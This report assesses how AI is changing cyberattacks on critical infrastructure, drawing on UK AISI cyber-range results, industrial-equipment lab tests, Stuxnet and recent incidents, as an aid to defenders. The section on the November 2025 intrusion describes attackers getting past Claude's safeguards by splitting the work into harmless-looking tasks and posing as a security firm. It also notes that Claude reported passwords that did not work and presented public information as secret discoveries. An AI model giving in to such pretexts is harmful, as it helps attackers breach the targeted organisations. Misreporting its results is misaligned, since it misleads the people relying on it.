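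In their joint warning of 22 June 2026, the security agencies of the United States and four allies, known as the "Five Eyes", said how soon AI would transform hacking and defence: "not years, it is months". Reuters described the three-page statement as light on details. The statement mostly repeated standard advice, such as patching quickly and keeping systems off the internet unless they need to be there, and urged defenders to use AI as well.

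More than 100 signatories, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, warned in an open letter published on 27 August that there was only a "limited window" to strengthen defences. CBS News, which reported the letter in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats* (2026), named hospitals among the institutions that could soon face sophisticated attacks.

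Both warnings fit the transition period that Bengio described in January 2025, and both imply that defenders can still act in time. Neither is strong evidence about whether attackers or operators gain more from AI. Several signatories of the letter sell AI that defenders would buy, so they have a commercial interest in making the threat seem urgent. The agencies' warning deserves more weight because they have no product to sell and may know of attacks that are still secret, but they published little that an outsider could check.

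The most useful evidence would compare how long operators take to install fixes with how long attackers take to exploit the flaws. The first Key Update gives only the attackers' time, which is sometimes just days. For defenders, the January 2025 edition relies on Heartbleed, a flaw more than a decade old that mainly affected ordinary internet servers. Its section on cyberattacks has no figure for power companies or hospitals, so it is hard to know whether their exposure is growing or by how much.

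### Preparing for attacks that succeed

Operators can limit the damage even if they do not find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Bengio and colleagues devote a section of the 2026 edition to societal resilience, meaning a society's ability to resist shocks, keep working through them, recover and adapt.

For cyberattacks, their examples are mostly familiar security measures. A power company could require a second proof of identity at login, so that a stolen password is not enough to get in. It could also separate its office and control networks, and keep offline copies of its data so that it can recover without paying a ransom. Reporting attacks would help other companies prepare. These measures work whether a person or an AI found the flaw, and they make attacks less damaging. This counts as a shift towards defence under the 2026 edition's definition.

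Little research has tested how well such measures work against AI-enabled attacks, and the examples come from earlier experience without AI. Each organisation also has a reason to spend too little on them, because the benefits of resilience spread across society. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, a hospital with excellent backups may still have to cancel operations if the local water company has none.

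## How far AI can attack infrastructure by itself, and what incidents show

How well operators need to prepare depends partly on whether attackers still need a skilled team. In January 2025, Bengio wrote that there were no realistic tests on mock-ups of physical infrastructure and no public evidence of AI automating attacks like Stuxnet. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". Tests later that year made that statement out of date, at least for office networks that nobody was actively defending. AI has now been tested on industrial equipment too, but what it did fell well short of Stuxnet.

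### What the makers of Stuxnet had to know

Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, a plant where Iran enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. It changed the centrifuges' speed so that they broke or wore out, while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. Outside estimates put the loss at about 1,000 centrifuges. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have built Stuxnet, though neither has admitted it.

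Besides breaking in, the malware's makers had to know which speeds would damage the machines, how gradually to damage them so that the failures looked like faulty equipment, and which readings the operators relied on. They reportedly tested it on real centrifuges first. Little of this knowledge would help anyone attack a water treatment plant, where the equipment, safety systems and ways of causing harm are different.

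AI probably lowers this barrier somewhat, because language models can provide a lot of general engineering knowledge. They are less likely to have details of how a particular plant is set up. An attacker might steal that information from the plant's office network and have AI read through it, which could save weeks of work. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) also reports that the security company Kaspersky expects attackers to benefit eventually from the knowledge that accumulates as industrial firms ask public AI models about their control-system problems. That would depend on AI companies training their models on those conversations, or on someone stealing the conversations.

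Isolation is another obstacle. Natanz kept its control systems off the internet, so Stuxnet had to work without outside instructions. An AI agent usually runs on a large computer elsewhere and needs a connection to its target. Bengio and colleagues note that security researchers have found experimental malware that contacts an AI service while running, but that current models are too large to put inside the malware itself. AI could help design an attack on a plant that is properly cut off from the internet but couldn't easily adapt it once it was under way, though many plants are less isolated.

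### The British tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results from three cyber ranges, on which models worked without human help. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's office network, from reconnaissance to full control. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Zero Energy is an office network despite its name, and OpenAI's Astra models beat it in December.

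| Results published | Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
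| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Before April 2026, no model had finished The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The statement in the 2026 edition was fair when it came out in February, because even the best models usually stalled partway through.

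Long attacks are difficult because small failure rates compound. If every step is equally hard and one failure ends the attempt, a model that succeeds at 95% of steps would finish a 32-step attack only 19% of the time. At 98% per step, it would finish 52% of the time. Real agents can retry a failed step, so this is only a rough guide, but it helps explain how a fairly small improvement in a model can make a long attack much more likely to succeed.

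A month later, a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the increase from three to six could be luck. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version was also the first to complete Cooling Tower. Of the British results, this is the most relevant to infrastructure, but it is hard to interpret. The earlier version had got stuck on the ordinary IT part of the range, so its failure was only weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. Three successes in ten are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

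Both ranges were easy targets in some ways. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI also planted a weak route into The Last Ones for models to find.

Zero Energy has no planted route and much stronger security. AISI built it over five months with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. It was supposed to stay difficult for some time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault.

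The attacks were also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI found that the models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which no model had done on its earlier ranges. In the tests that the 2026 edition cited, agents couldn't recover even from simple errors.

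GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in all twelve completed runs, which implies a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. That is reliable by most standards, but it applies to only one network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, found an average success rate of 59% on a different set of full attack scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Zero Energy left out several things that an attacker would face. It had automated security software but no security team to investigate alerts and respond. AISI switched off a standard Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, although this also gave the models fewer ways in. A setup mistake let the models reach internal systems that should have been inaccessible at the start. AISI also disabled the models' safeguards, so a member of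 the public would not get the same help.

The test may have understated the models' abilities in other ways too. AISI did not test them with a human expert steering, and a bigger budget or better surrounding software might have helped. AISI therefore calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". Even so, a model that solved Zero Energy would have completed only the first part of an attack on a power company.

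### Tests on industrial equipment

Booz Allen, an American consultancy, has tested the later part of an attack. It gave AI models eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory with real industrial equipment, according to Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. ("OT" stands for operational technology, which includes industrial control systems.) The models met every objective on the unfamiliar systems and found other approaches when blocked. Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes, and they also made equipment move.

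Bengio found in January 2025 that this kind of test was missing. The result is worrying because unfamiliar equipment was supposed to slow attackers down. But it comes from one laboratory, and Booz Allen, which chose the scenarios, sells cyber security services. A perfect score also suggests that the objectives were too easy to reveal the models' limits. Stuxnet damaged machines over months while the operators saw normal readings, which is much harder than making a machine move.

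AI can also help a person attack this equipment. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports on tests in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against programmable logic controllers used by water utilities and other industries. These small industrial computers switch pumps, valves and motors on and off, and Stuxnet tampered with the same type of device. For the next few years, this kind of help may matter more than full autonomy, because a hacker who lacks only industrial knowledge can do the rest of the attack without AI.

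### Defenders who respond

The biggest gap in these tests is probably that no one is trying to stop the attack. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, RAND, an American research institute, argues that future tests should include active defenders, because models may soon solve every range that doesn't respond to attacks. AISI said in April that it planned to add active monitoring and real-time response to its ranges, but Zero Energy had only the automated part.

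An exercise with human attackers suggests that the outcome of an attack depends heavily on whether defenders respond. Testers from CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, gained initial access to both a water facility and a government organisation. Staff at the water facility quickly detected and isolated them, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts, as Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*.

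This was a single facility, so it doesn't show that water companies are generally safe. An AI attacker may also leave less time to react. If the 16 minutes in Booz Allen's laboratory are close to typical, a utility whose security staff work only office hours would not discover an overnight attack until the next morning. But an agent that has never had to avoid detection may be easy to notice. Nobody can tell which effect is larger until someone runs the same models against a defended range.

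### The intrusion that Anthropic reported in November 2025

The 2026 edition's figure of 80–90% comes from the best-known real case. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. They got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to be a security company testing its clients' defences.

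People chose the targets and set up the system that directed Claude. After that, by Anthropic's account, they stepped in at only four to six decision points in each operation, such as approving the move from studying a network to breaking into it. Claude did most of the rest, including searching for flaws, collecting passwords and sorting through stolen data. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

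If the 80–90% is a share of working time, the same number of people could run five to ten times as many operations. Bengio and colleagues have this danger in mind when they describe human involvement as a bottleneck. But the remaining 10–20% may require the most skill. A group that can't choose a valuable target or recognise a false result would gain much less from having AI do the rest.

Security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing too little for others to check its account. The company did not name the victims, explain how it had calculated the percentage, or publish the technical traces that other organisations would need to look for the same attackers in their own networks. Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence, so it has some interest in making attacks by AI seem impressive. But it was also admitting that criminals or spies had misused its own product for weeks, which is a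 reason to take its basic account of the intrusion seriously, though the percentage deserves less trust.

The targets included chemical manufacturers, but the goal was espionage, and Anthropic did not report any attempt to interfere with a physical process.

Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

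### Attackers who reached controllers without needing AI

Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran has been attacking programmable logic controllers at American government facilities, water systems and energy companies. Help Net Security reports that the attackers copied project files from the devices and changed the data on operators' screens. The controllers were reachable from the internet and accepted the attackers' connections, so the group did not need to exploit a software flaw.

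This campaign got closer to physical equipment than the intrusion Anthropic reported, and its method did not require AI. It suggests that attackers can sometimes reach equipment such as a pump in far fewer steps than the attack chain implies. At such a site, an AI that can carry out 32 steps adds little, because the attacker needs only a few. AI could still help attackers find exposed devices faster, or explain what the copied files mean and how to use them. The second possibility is more serious, since changing a display falls far short of causing a lasting failure.

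### Why an 87% rise in attacks doesn't measure AI's effect

Bengio and colleagues judge that AI's part in the rise of data theft and ransomware is probably secondary to other factors, even though they quote the 87% rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations. (Confusingly, they also quote an 87% rise from a different source, which covers ransomware and other destructive attacks in general.)

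The judgement is compatible with the rise, because a count of attacks can grow for many reasons besides AI. If the number of criminal groups grew by 50% and better detection uncovered 20% more of their attacks, recorded attacks would rise by 80% even if AI had no effect. These numbers are invented, but nobody has published real ones detailed enough to rule out something similar. The count also includes attacks that only locked office computers, so it can't show whether more attackers are reaching control systems.

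Bengio and colleagues are more confident about phishing, and think AI has very likely contributed to its increase. AI can clearly write persuasive messages, and several sources describe attackers using it to do so. For ransomware, the report has examples of AI-written malware but no good evidence of how common it is. It adds that some attackers would probably not have launched their attacks without AI, so AI could be decisive for a few inexperienced criminals even if it has little effect on the total number of attacks.

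Better data could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could run the same decoy systems for several years without changing how they detect attacks, so that improved detection could not explain an increase. They could also track the number of active groups and the attacks per group. If AI mainly saves labour, each group should attack more often. If it mainly helps beginners, there should be more new groups, and some should carry out attacks that previously required years of experience.

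Neither measure would prove that AI was the cause, since criminals also buy better tools from one another. Investigators would need to match victims' reports with AI companies' records of misuse to show that, and they would still miss attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers. Utilities could at least report whether they found signs of AI use, how far the attackers got and whether they reached a control system. Even a few dozen such reports would be better evidence of the danger to infrastructure than another total for ransomware.

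When Britain's NCSC published its annual report in early November 2026, software makers were fixing flaws at a much higher rate, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

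Both observations can be true if existing attackers have simply started to use AI for attacks they would have made anyway. The NCSC's description partly fits this explanation. The agency said the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and their AI agents used tools already available to a typical attacker. But it also said AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which should eventually increase their number. It expects infrastructure to be among the targets, and the full title of its November *Cyber chief* announcement warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.
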